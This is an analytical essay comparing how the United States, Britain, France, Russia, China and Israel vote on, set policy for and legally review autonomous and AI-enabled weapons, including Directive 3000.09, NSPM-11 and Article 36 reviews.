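The United States, Britain and France voted identically in 2023 and 2024, which is consistent with both their shared just war tradition and their alliance. Neither fits the 2025 vote, when the United States voted with Russia, and Britain and France did not. The six states compared here are too few to separate the two explanations much further, but 193 states have a vote in the Assembly, and many share a religion or philosophy with one of the six.

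Orthodox Christianity does not account for Russia's opposition. Greece, Bulgaria, Serbia and Georgia, all with Orthodox majorities, voted yes in both 2023 and 2024. Belarus, Russia's closest ally, voted no with it both times. Confucian heritage does not account for China's abstentions either, since Japan, South Korea, Vietnam and Singapore voted yes in both years. Israel is the only state with a Jewish majority, so the same comparison can't be made for Jewish tradition.

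Military capability does better. Nine states have nuclear weapons, which is a crude but convenient marker of a serious military power.

| Share of voting states that did not vote yes | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| All other states | 10 of 158 (6%) | 13 of 175 (7%) | 8 of 168 (5%) |

The 2025 column assumes that the nuclear-armed states not listed as opposing or abstaining voted yes. India voted no in 2023 and abstained in 2024, and the United States replaced it among the five in 2025. Türkiye and Iran, which have no nuclear weapons but export many armed drones, abstained all three times. Britain and France, which look like exceptions, joined the United States, Russia and Israel in voting against another resolution in December 2025 that demanded human control over AI in nuclear command systems.

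Military capability does not explain every vote either. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, yet it voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and has supported a ban for longer than almost any other state. It may want a treaty because it expects to lose an arms race with India, its richer rival. The American reversal is harder to explain by capability, since American forces were just as capable when Biden's diplomats voted yes.

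Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all voted yes in 2023 and abstained in 2024, when Russia's war was in its third year. The text of the resolutions may have mattered more to these votes than fear of an attack. Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, voted yes both times, and in 2025 only Poland of the six still abstained, though Russia was no less dangerous to the other five. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York in which no single state would have a veto. The 2025 resolution did not repeat them, which Stop Killer Robots regretted in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), so states that wanted to keep the subject in the CCW had less reason to abstain.

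Catholic teaching offers the best test of whether a tradition can matter, because the Church has taken an unusually clear position and has many countries to influence. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV has also urged quick action since Pope Francis's appeal in 2024. The Holy See can't vote in the UN General Assembly because it is an observer, but it belongs to the CCW and has argued there for binding rules.

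A Catholic heritage makes little difference to how states vote on limits, because nearly all states vote yes. Of the 19 Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking states of Latin America, 18 voted in 2023, all in favor. In 2024, 17 of 18 (94%) voted yes and Nicaragua abstained. The share among all states without nuclear weapons that year was 93%.

The difference appears among the states that propose negotiations and sponsor resolutions. Catholicism is, or long was, the main religion in six of the seven countries that proposed negotiations in 2026, all but New Zealand. If a quarter of UN members counted as Catholic, seven states drawn at random would include six or more Catholic ones about once in 745 draws. By the same loose standard, 19 of the 31 sponsors of the 2025 resolution were Catholic, from Ireland and Malta to the Philippines.

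Those odds exaggerate the Church's influence, because diplomats recruit neighbouring countries as sponsors. Latin American governments had already jointly called for a treaty at a 2023 meeting in Costa Rica. Most of the sponsors also had no autonomous weapons programme to protect, and only one of the 31, Belgium, belonged to NATO. Other Catholic NATO members, such as Italy, Spain and Portugal, voted yes in 2023 and 2024 but didn't sponsor the 2025 text. Poland, which is among the most Catholic countries in Europe and the fastest to rearm, abstained twice. Catholic teaching may help decide which governments campaign for a treaty, but its effect is hard to find among those that would have to give up weapons they want.

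## What published national policies require of human commanders

Officers answer to their own ministry's policy far more directly than to anything their diplomats vote for. Such a policy can forbid an action, leave it to a commander's discretion, or forbid it but let a named official lift the ban. It can also cite national values, but these affect targeting only if the policy attaches a prohibition to them. The United States publishes much more than the other five states. It has also changed its policy several times since 2012, which allows a comparison within one country over time.

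### The American directive on autonomy in weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires engineers to design weapons with autonomous functions so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is the central rule in both the first version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and the second, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Federation of American Scientists reported that the first version was meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", such as a weapon firing on something its crew did not mean to attack, and the second version has the same purpose.

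American officials deliberately left the "appropriate" level of judgment undefined. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level varies with a weapon's operating environment. A 2018 government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), called the word "a flexible term". Judgment is also a looser standard than control, because people decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon but need not steer it or approve each target. A commander who sends a munition to hunt radars in one valley for two hours has exercised judgment, even if nobody sees the radar it hits.

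The directive does not ban any type of weapon and only determines which ones need extra scrutiny, according to Lawfare, which described a widespread belief inside and outside the Pentagon that it bans some. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials have said they may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do.

The directive restricts commanders in two ways. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area they intended must break off or get further input from an operator. Commanders also may not use or modify a weapon in a more autonomous way than officials have approved. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, shows how the second rule could limit a commander. Just Security reports that the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but that Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still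 makes the final decision to attack. Suppose officials have approved the drone only for use with an operator making that decision, and jamming cuts the radio link. A commander who obeyed the directive could not have set the drone to carry on and choose its own targets, and so would lose strikes it could have made. Officials could later lift this restriction by approving the more autonomous use.

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear when targets move. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as one formation of tanks. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Unless the operator's original choice still covers each tank, the drones have changed from semi-autonomous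 to autonomous weapons in mid-flight without anyone changing a setting. The directive's glossary does not resolve this case, although it rules out the broadest reading of "specific target group" by excluding "a particular model of tank."

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals that many autonomous weapons need "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) counts this among the directive's significant loopholes. The waiver removes senior officials' check on whether a weapon complies with the rule on human judgment, though the rule itself still applies. A country at war can nearly always find an urgent need. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, which makes abuse riskier but doesn't prevent it.

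The 2023 text does not mention American values or any religious or philosophical teaching. The closest it comes is a requirement to follow the Pentagon's five AI principles. The glossary includes a warning against too much caution: minimising failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Most of the text concerns testing, cybersecurity, training and readable displays, as one would expect if officials distrusted their own software but still wanted to use it.

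### What changed in 2023

The revision changed less than its publicity suggested. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it added no major new limits but turned a vague review process into a usable procedure, with a flowchart and a working group. The timing may have been partly administrative, since the 2012 directive was due to expire in November 2022 unless officials renewed it, and the new version took effect two months later.

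The 2012 version explicitly required that semi-autonomous armed drones not select new targets by themselves after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 version does not state this requirement. A drone that officials intended to select new targets in that situation would now count as autonomous and normally need senior approval, so the practical difference may be small. But the safeguard now depends on what officials say they intend rather than on a plain instruction to designers.

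Officials have not fully carried out the directive's ethical requirements. The directive binds commanders to the five principles and to a plan for implementing them, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were unfinished in April 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts. A council meant to help did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a gap that began under President Biden and continued under President Trump. Officials also acknowledged to the auditors that AI weapons projects do not always closely follow the guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

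Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 one told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The phrase "in the loop" is not in the 2023 text, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before that revision, pointed out that it had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The official may have been describing practice accurately, but practice can change without an amendment to the directive, and a reader of the quotation would think a human in the loop was a fixed requirement.

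### The order to rewrite it in line with "American values"

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which directs the government to "responsibly accelerate" military and intelligence uses of AI "in line with American values". It gives Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews of the directive after that.

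The memorandum does not define American values, but the surrounding text suggests what the term means. It calls the American military the most moral in history and attributes public trust in it to an unbroken chain of command. The updated directive must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". Under the heading of accountability, officials may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. Commanders remain responsible for meeting these obligations.

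Nearly all of those protections are for Americans. The memorandum mentions civilians near a target once, where it says AI can enable precise operations that reduce harm to them. It never uses the phrase "human judgment", and it uses "human oversight" only in a complaint that competitors neglect it. Like General Moore's 2023 remarks, the memorandum presents American forces as moral and rivals as careless, without naming any attack that American forces must forgo.

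The memorandum also replaced Biden's memorandum of October 2024, whose title ended with "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence", according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House accuses the older memorandum of imposing "ideological mandates". Biden's officials had also justified their policy by values they called democratic. A framework they issued with the memorandum barred agencies from using AI to take humans out of the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Trump cancelled the memorandum and its "associated guidance", which apparently includes that framework.

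The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. There is no reliable public report on whether the Pentagon issued the new directive, so outsiders can't tell what the rewrite changes. By law, the defense secretary must notify the defense committees in Congress of any change within 30 days and explain it, but he doesn't have to notify the public. If the new text drops "appropriate levels of human judgment" or lets commanders widen a weapon's autonomy on their own, it would remove a limit. Adding definitions for AI agents that plan attacks, as Just Security recommended, could instead extend the directive to software it now leaves out.

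DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes a letter to Hegseth from Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran. Gallego warned that a rushed rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that foreign governments might then close their bases to American forces. By that account, he argued mainly from risks to American troops and power. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less worried because he expected the military to insist on weapons that work. Neither man's argument depends on a national ethical tradition.

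### Congress's attempt to write the rule into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence act for fiscal 2027 five days after Trump signed the memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and partly define what the phrase requires. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. They would need adequate monitoring data, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets.

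These requirements are firmer than the directive. A record of why a weapon selected a target would let an investigator check a commander's account. The requirement for manual control, read strictly, could rule out a munition that flies beyond radio range. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the testing office that would have to check the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary mentions permission for a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

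The House Armed Services Committee drafted a section titled "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems", along with others on reporting AI incidents and deploying AI models rapidly. The House and Senate must agree on one text, and as of early December 2026 there is no reliable account of the final wording. The drafts therefore show what committee members wanted but don't establish what commanders must do.

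### Whether a fixed tradition can explain the American changes

| Date | President | Text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Obama | Directive 3000.09 | Requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| February 2020 | Trump | Five AI principles | Adds duties of care and a way to switch systems off |
| January 2023 | Biden | Revised directive | Keeps the phrase and clarifies the procedure |
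| October 2024 | Biden | Memorandum on AI and national security | Comes with a list of prohibited uses |
| June 2026 | Trump | NSPM-11 | Cancels the 2024 memorandum and orders a new directive |

The US government issued a list of prohibited AI uses in October 2024 and cancelled it in June 2026. American traditions were much the same on both dates, so they can't explain the change.

Someone who believes national traditions shape policy can reply that America has several, and that different ones prevail at different times. On this account, Biden's officials drew on a strand of legalism favouring written limits, and Trump's drew on a strand excusing harsh means in a vital war, so the reversal also came from American tradition.

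The record fits this reply poorly. Trump left Directive 3000.09 in force throughout his first term, and his Pentagon adopted the five AI principles. If the permissive strand belonged to his side of American politics, that side should have loosened the rules then. In June 2026, while a Republican president was pressing for speed, the Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted a text that largely followed a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The two strands do not divide neatly between the parties, or even between one president's two terms.

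The theory's defenders would have to specify in advance which strand will prevail and when. If it is whichever strand the current administration prefers, then the administration explains the change and the tradition only supplies the vocabulary. Other causes explain the timing better. By 2026 language models could help staffs plan strikes, which they could not do in 2020, and the Pentagon had just fallen out with a supplier over limits on its model. The memorandum also cites competitors' progress as a reason to hurry.

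Tradition is a more plausible explanation for what did not change. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" outlasted three changes of president, and senators of both parties wanted it in law. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat whose proposals contributed to the draft, told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Many Americans, including officers, probably share that belief. But the phrase may also have lasted because it is so flexible that commanders have had little reason to oppose it.

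### Britain's "context-appropriate" involvement

In its June 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry argues that such weapons could not satisfy humanitarian law or Britain's own values and standards.

The prohibition depends on what counts as involvement, which under the policy can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. A British officer could therefore launch the radar-hunting munition into the valley as lawfully as an American could. Like the American term "appropriate", "context-appropriate" does not specify how much involvement is required, and the ministry has not published a minimum for any context.

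Britain's five principles for defence AI are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The last four have close American equivalents. Human-centricity, which sounds more distinctively ethical, requires officials to weigh a system's good effects on people as well as its bad ones. The Ministry of Defence observed that there may be a strong ethical case for using a system that does good. If tests showed that an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, this principle would support using the weapon.

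In December 2023 a House of Lords committee concluded, in *Proceed with Caution*, that the UK government had not lived up to its policy's aim of being "ambitious, safe, responsible". The Ministry of Defence issued more detailed rules in November 2024 in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The publication makes senior officers in each part of defence answerable for responsible AI and requires teams to assess the ethical risks of their projects. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

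These rules could stop a weapon before it reaches the forces, but they give much less guidance to an officer deciding whether to attack a target, who depends on rules of engagement that the ministry keeps secret. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The faster that network works, the more often someone will have to decide what human involvement the context requires. The 2022 policy is not a statute, so ministers can change it without a vote in Parliament.

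The British soldier's code judges conduct partly by how it affects the Army's effectiveness, so it gave little reason to expect a stricter rule. British policy is consistent with that code, but most of it could also have appeared in an American policy.

### France's refusal of full autonomy

French ministers have used the firmest moral language of the six governments. In April 2019 Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, said that France refused to entrust life-or-death decisions to a machine acting fully autonomously and beyond all human control, and promised that France would not deploy such weapons. The ministry's AI strategy, published that September, rests on the three principles she gave: compliance with international law, sufficient human control, and the permanent responsibility of commanders.

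Parly also said that these weapons were of no operational interest to a state whose forces respect the law. If she was right, France gives up nothing useful by refusing them. The refusal would become a constraint if French officers wanted a weapon that nobody could supervise, for example because jamming had made every radio link useless.

The defence ethics committee agreed with her in its 2021 opinion, citing honour, dignity, humanity, the continuity of the chain of command, and a constitutional principle that the state must have its armed forces freely at its disposal. The last two reasons concern who commands French weapons, and would apply equally to a state that did not value dignity. The committee also wanted France to continue research on autonomy, partly to prepare for enemies who might use fully autonomous weapons.

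French commanders keep wide discretion over everything short of full autonomy. The minister sets the policy on the committee's advice, so a later minister could abandon it without a formal waiver, though none has. In February 2025, France used its AI summit to promote a Paris declaration on keeping human control in AI-enabled weapons, which again rejects life-and-death decisions by weapons operating completely outside human control.

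The French position has been steadier than the American one, lasting through several defence ministers, and its wording is recognisably French. French talk of dignity suggested that France would refuse an autonomous weapon even if it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. Official policy supports this prediction for weapons beyond all control, but for partially autonomous weapons it allows much the same as American policy.

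### Russia's concept of 2022

In 2022 Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI, which Russia presented to the Geneva talks the next year. In its papers there, Russia accepts that people must keep control and that officials who order the use of a weapon are responsible for it. It lists ways to keep control, such as making the weapon reliable, limiting its targets and the time and area of its use, and letting an operator intervene or switch it off.

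Most of Russia's list resembles Pentagon policy, but Russia leaves more open. Its diplomats insist that each state should choose its own forms of control and that direct control by an operator is only one option. A 2019 Russian working paper went further, accepting intervention by either a human operator or an "upper-level control system", which, read literally, could allow one machine to supervise another.

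No published text identifies an official who can waive Russia's rules, perhaps because the rules require so little. Russia bases its arguments on law and sovereignty, not Orthodox teaching. Its code of AI ethics, which companies and officials drew up in 2021, applies only to civilian systems. Outsiders have no complete set of the orders given to Russian units, which may be stricter or looser than the Geneva papers.

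### China's position papers and unpublished regulations

In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, China called for weapons to stay under human control, for people to be able to suspend them at any time, and for humans to bear final responsibility. It also urged states not to pursue absolute military advantage through AI. In the 2022 paper, it limited the proposed ban to weapons with the five features already described.

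In the 2021 paper, the Chinese government appealed to the "common values of humanity", a favourite phrase of Xi Jinping's, and did not cite Mencius or *The Methods of the Sima*. It also wanted countries to observe national or regional ethical norms, which lets each government decide what those norms are. The government thus claims in its defence white paper that China has a peaceful national culture, but does not use that culture to justify a particular limit on AI weapons.

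Both papers address other governments. The rules for Chinese officers are in regulations such as the trial outline on joint operations, which took effect in November 2020 and which the armed forces have not published. Chinese units have political commissars beside their commanders, and Party committees take the major decisions, but outsiders do not know what rank can authorise an autonomous attack or whether a commander may suspend the rules in an emergency.

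Outsiders can't tell whether the regulations owe more to the Party's fear of losing control or to moral teaching. The position papers contain no rule on which officers hold authority or how much time an operator must have. The phrase "suspend at any time" fits the Party's fear of losing control slightly better, because it protects the commander's power to stop a weapon without requiring anyone to examine the target.

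### Israel's statements

Israel has not published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09 or a set of military AI principles like Britain's. Apart from its delegates' general remarks in Geneva about human judgment, the main evidence of its policy is the IDF's public statements.

In 2024, the IDF responded to press reports about its targeting by describing its decision-support systems as tools for analysts. It said its directives require analysts to examine each proposed target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the further restrictions in the IDF's own orders.

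On paper this is one of the more demanding rules in the comparison, because it requires a person to check the machine's proposal. American, British and French policies on autonomous weapons do not require such a check for individual targets. But the IDF has not published the directives, and the statement sets no minimum time for an independent examination, which could take an hour or a few seconds. The statement also does not identify who may relax the additional restrictions, which could matter more than the check.

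The statement also contains little of the ethical language that the IDF uses to describe itself elsewhere. The IDF publishes its code of ethics but keeps its orders on using the software secret. The published texts therefore set out an unusually explicit ethical tradition but almost no policy, and a reader cannot tell from them whether the two are connected.

### The six policies compared

All six governments keep a person responsible. None forbids a weapon from finding its own target within limits set by a commander, although Israel's position is inferred from its silence on autonomous weapons. Mercy aside, American, French and Chinese officials all have a reason to want weapons that commanders can control, because a weapon they can't control is dangerous to the state that owns it. None of the six governments has published a minimum time for an operator to judge a strike. The American Senate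 draft comes closest to guaranteeing operators the information they would need, because it requires adequate monitoring data.

| State | What the published policy forbids | What it leaves to discretion | Who can waive or change it | National values cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2023 text) | Using a weapon more autonomously than officials approved | The "appropriate" level of human judgment | The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior approvals; the president can order a rewrite | None in the directive; "American values" in NSPM-11 |
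| United Kingdom | Weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement" | Whether involvement means live supervision or limits set beforehand | Ministers can change the policy | Yes, British values and standards |
| France | Fully autonomous lethal weapons | The area, time and targets of partially autonomous weapons | The minister can change the policy | Yes, chiefly the French soldier's commitments |
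| Russia | No specific type of weapon | The form of human control | Unknown | None; the arguments are legal |
| China | Would ban only weapons with all five features on its list | How much autonomy a weapon has, if people can suspend it | Unknown; army regulations are secret | "Common values of humanity" |
| Israel | Acting on software's proposed targets without an analyst's check, by the IDF's account | How long and how thoroughly the analyst checks | Unknown; the directives are secret | Little in its statements on AI; prominent in the IDF's general code |

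## How new weapons are reviewed before use

Policies that call for "appropriate" or "context-appropriate" human involvement do not specify what those words mean for a particular drone or missile. The lawyers, engineers and officials who examine a weapon before forces may use it decide much of that.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Governments choose their own review procedure. No international body checks their work, and they don't have to publish their findings. Researchers have identified regular review procedures in only a minority of the protocol's more than 170 parties.

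A reviewer usually asks four questions:

1. Does a treaty that binds the state ban this kind of weapon, as with lasers designed to blind?
2. Does the weapon cause more suffering than its military purpose requires?
3. Can its users direct it at a military target and limit its effects?
4. Would it do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?

Some lawyers also test weapons against the Martens clause, an old provision that the protocol repeats. Where treaties are silent, it protects people under the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". The clause is the easiest way for an ethical tradition to enter a legal review, because a reviewer could invoke it against a weapon that breaks no specific rule. But governments disagree about whether it can ban a weapon by itself. Public conscience is also hard to determine when people say that machines should never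 decide over life and death, but give autonomous weapons a middling rating.

Reviewers consider a weapon's normal, expected use. A rifle passes review even though a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it, because telling prisoners from fighters is the soldier's job. In an autonomous weapon, software does part of that job, so reviewers also have to judge how well the software does it and in what settings.

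### A drone whose software changes after approval

Suppose reviewers approve a drone that hunts armoured vehicles. In tests, its software flags 95% of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. The testers assumed an open front, where the search area might contain 50 of each. A commander then sends it over farmland with 5 armoured vehicles and 500 civilian ones.

Later the enemy fits metal cages over its tanks, and the software starts to miss them. Engineers retrain it on new pictures and get detection back to 95%. But the software now mistakes some covered farm trailers for caged tanks, and its error rate on civilian vehicles rises to 3%. If the drones attacked everything they flagged, these would be the shares of strikes that hit civilian vehicles:

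| | Open front | Farmland |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | 1% | 51% |
| Updated software | 3% | 76% |

The move to farmland hurt the drone's performance more than the update did, although nobody had changed the software at that point. The update would have looked like an improvement in a test that measured only how many tanks the drone found.

Article 36 does not settle whether the updated drone is "new", but American rules are more specific. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of modifications as well as purchases. A weapon that has passed the Pentagon's extra senior review must go through it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. An engineer who considered the retraining routine maintenance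 and a lawyer who had seen the farmland figures could still reasonably disagree about whether it required a new review.

The directive requires engineers to retest a weapon after changes to make sure its safety features still work. Before fielding the weapon, they must also show that they can reprogram it quickly to correct faults. These requirements conflict when software changes fast. If engineers released an update every two weeks and a full review took two months, four more versions would arrive before reviewers finished the first.

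A drone that kept learning during its missions would soon be running software that nobody had tested. Reviewers could forbid this learning, or approve the drone only for open country, but such conditions protect civilians only if the officer who launches the drone knows and follows them.

### The American legal review and senior review

The United States began requiring legal reviews of new weapons in 1974, three years before diplomats finished Article 36. Military lawyers in each service generally conduct these reviews. In 2012, a Pentagon directive added a review by senior officials for autonomous weapons. Trump has ordered a rewrite of that directive, so the details here come from the 2023 version.

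The senior review has two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. They examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before troops may use the weapon, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman and the under secretary for acquisition examine test results, training and a completed legal review. At both stages, the officials check that the design allows the required human judgment and that any AI is consistent with the Pentagon's five ethical principles. They could therefore refuse a lawful weapon if, for example, nobody could trace how it chose its targets.

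Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same limit on targets
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

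Officials added the exemption for uncrewed vehicles in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depended on the word "defending" in it. A robot dog carrying supplies in enemy territory could have an autonomous cannon for self-defence without a senior review, and it could fire on enemy tanks if it wandered near them. The tanks would count as equipment, although they would probably have people inside.

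The senior review also does not cover laboratory work, field experiments, or systems that are not weapons. This last group appears to include most decision-support software, so a program that nominated hundreds of buildings for bombing could avoid a review that a munition searching for a single radar would need. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right.

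In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive review by the officials who would apply the ethical principles. The waiver does not cover the services' separate duty to conduct a legal review, so a lawyer should still review the weapon.

Nobody outside the government knows how many weapons have passed or failed the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it. Michael Horowitz confirmed before the Pentagon revised its rules in 2023 that no part of the department had triggered the complete process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Officials then stopped answering, and DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* quotes a senior Pentagon expert who said in August 2023 that reviews had started but the details were classified.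 The Pentagon must report to Congress every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, so some legislators may know more.

The Pentagon's original review process could have influenced weapon design even though no weapon entered it. Lawfare reports that some Pentagon leaders treated the process as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. If project managers kept an operator in charge of each attack just to avoid the paperwork, the review constrained American forces for a decade without rejecting any weapon. It would have had this effect only because the procedure was confusing, a problem the 2023 revision fixed.

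### Reviews in the other five states

In Britain, lawyers from the three armed services review weapons at key stages of their purchase. The lawyers work at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the defence ministry's think tank. They consider both current law and how it may develop, so they can advise ministers against a weapon that a future treaty might ban. The ministry has described the process publicly but does not publish the reviews. In November 2024 it introduced ethical assessments for AI generally, which cover decision-support software; the American senior review does not. An outside panel advised the ministry on the ethics of its 2022 AI policy but had no power over any project.

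Defence ministry lawyers take part in France's legal reviews of new weapons, which the ministry doesn't publish. The ministry's ethics committee, which then-minister Florence Parly set up in January 2020, has 18 civilian and military members. It gives the minister opinions on broad subjects, such as autonomy in weapons or technology that enhances soldiers' bodies. It doesn't approve individual weapons, and the minister may ignore its advice. But it has published several opinions with its reasons, so outsiders can see which moral arguments the committee accepts.

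Article 36 doesn't bind Israel, but Israeli delegates have told the Geneva talks that Israel reviews new weapons anyway. The Military Advocate General's Corps, the IDF's legal branch, takes part in these reviews. Israel has not published a procedure that shows what happens when the lawyers object. It is also unclear whether they reviewed Habsora, which is software that recommends targets and may not count as a weapon.

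In its papers for the Geneva talks, Russia accepts the duty to review new weapons and cites national reviews as a reason no new treaty is needed. It also insists that states may decide for themselves how to conduct these reviews, and it has not described its own in detail.

China's National Defense Law affirms the duty to observe treaties, but the Lieber Institute reports that China has published no detailed review procedure. Gerald Mako found little public information on whether lawyers examine AI targeting systems early in their design. China is more open about its export checks, which concern the buyer more than the weapon. The State Council and the Central Military Commission must approve sales of military equipment, and buyers must supply certificates stating who will use it and how.

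| State | Who reviews | When | Power to stop a weapon | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Service lawyers; three senior officials for many autonomous weapons | Before purchase or modification; senior review before development and before use | Senior officials can refuse, unless the deputy secretary waives their review | The rules, but no senior review results |
| United Kingdom | Service lawyers; project teams assess ethical risk | Key points in a purchase | Lawyers advise; senior officials can refuse ethically risky projects | The rules, but no reviews |
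| France | Ministry lawyers; the ethics committee on broad subjects | During procurement; the committee when the minister asks | The committee only advises; the minister decides | Several committee opinions, but no reviews |
| Israel | Military lawyers | Before use, by Israel's account | Unknown | General statements |
| Russia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | General statements |
| China | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The duty to obey treaties, and export rules |

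### Whether ethics has ever stopped an AI weapon

An ethical tradition would affect reviews only if reviewers refused or altered a weapon that the law allows. There is no public record of this happening to an AI weapon in any of the six states.

Parly renounced fully autonomous weapons nine months before she created France's ethics committee. The committee also opposed them, but its members were giving reasons for a decision she had already made, so France is not the exception it might seem to be.

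In early 2019 the US Army asked companies to help develop ATLAS, software meant to let armoured vehicles find and engage targets at least three times faster than crews could by hand. After alarmed press coverage, the Army added to its notice a promise that the project would follow Directive 3000.09, but it didn't announce any change to the software.

The clearest American case of restraint beyond existing law concerns lasers. In 1988 a Pentagon legal opinion concluded that forces could lawfully use lasers that might blind enemy soldiers. In 1995, after a campaign by the ICRC and others, Defense Secretary William Perry renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently, partly because many people found them repugnant. The Pentagon cancelled an Army laser weapon within weeks.

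Reviews may have had effects that nobody announced. A lawyer who joins a project early can persuade engineers to drop a feature before there is a design to reject. But governments accused of building killer robots have good reason to publicise such cases, and none of the six has described one in which the objection was ethical rather than legal.

### Testers and lawyers in 2025 and 2026

Testers need to find out whether a drone mistakes trailers for tanks before it is used over farmland. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic tests of major weapons. In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink and ended all its contractor support. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within about a month and recovered to 45 by January 2026.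 According to CBS News, Hegseth expected to save over $300 million a year from an office that cost about $377 million.

The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, but it now has almost four programmes per civilian post, up from three. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings had grown. The gap in oversight is widest for weapons the Pentagon buys quickly. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in one fast-track scheme. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to extend its oversight there.

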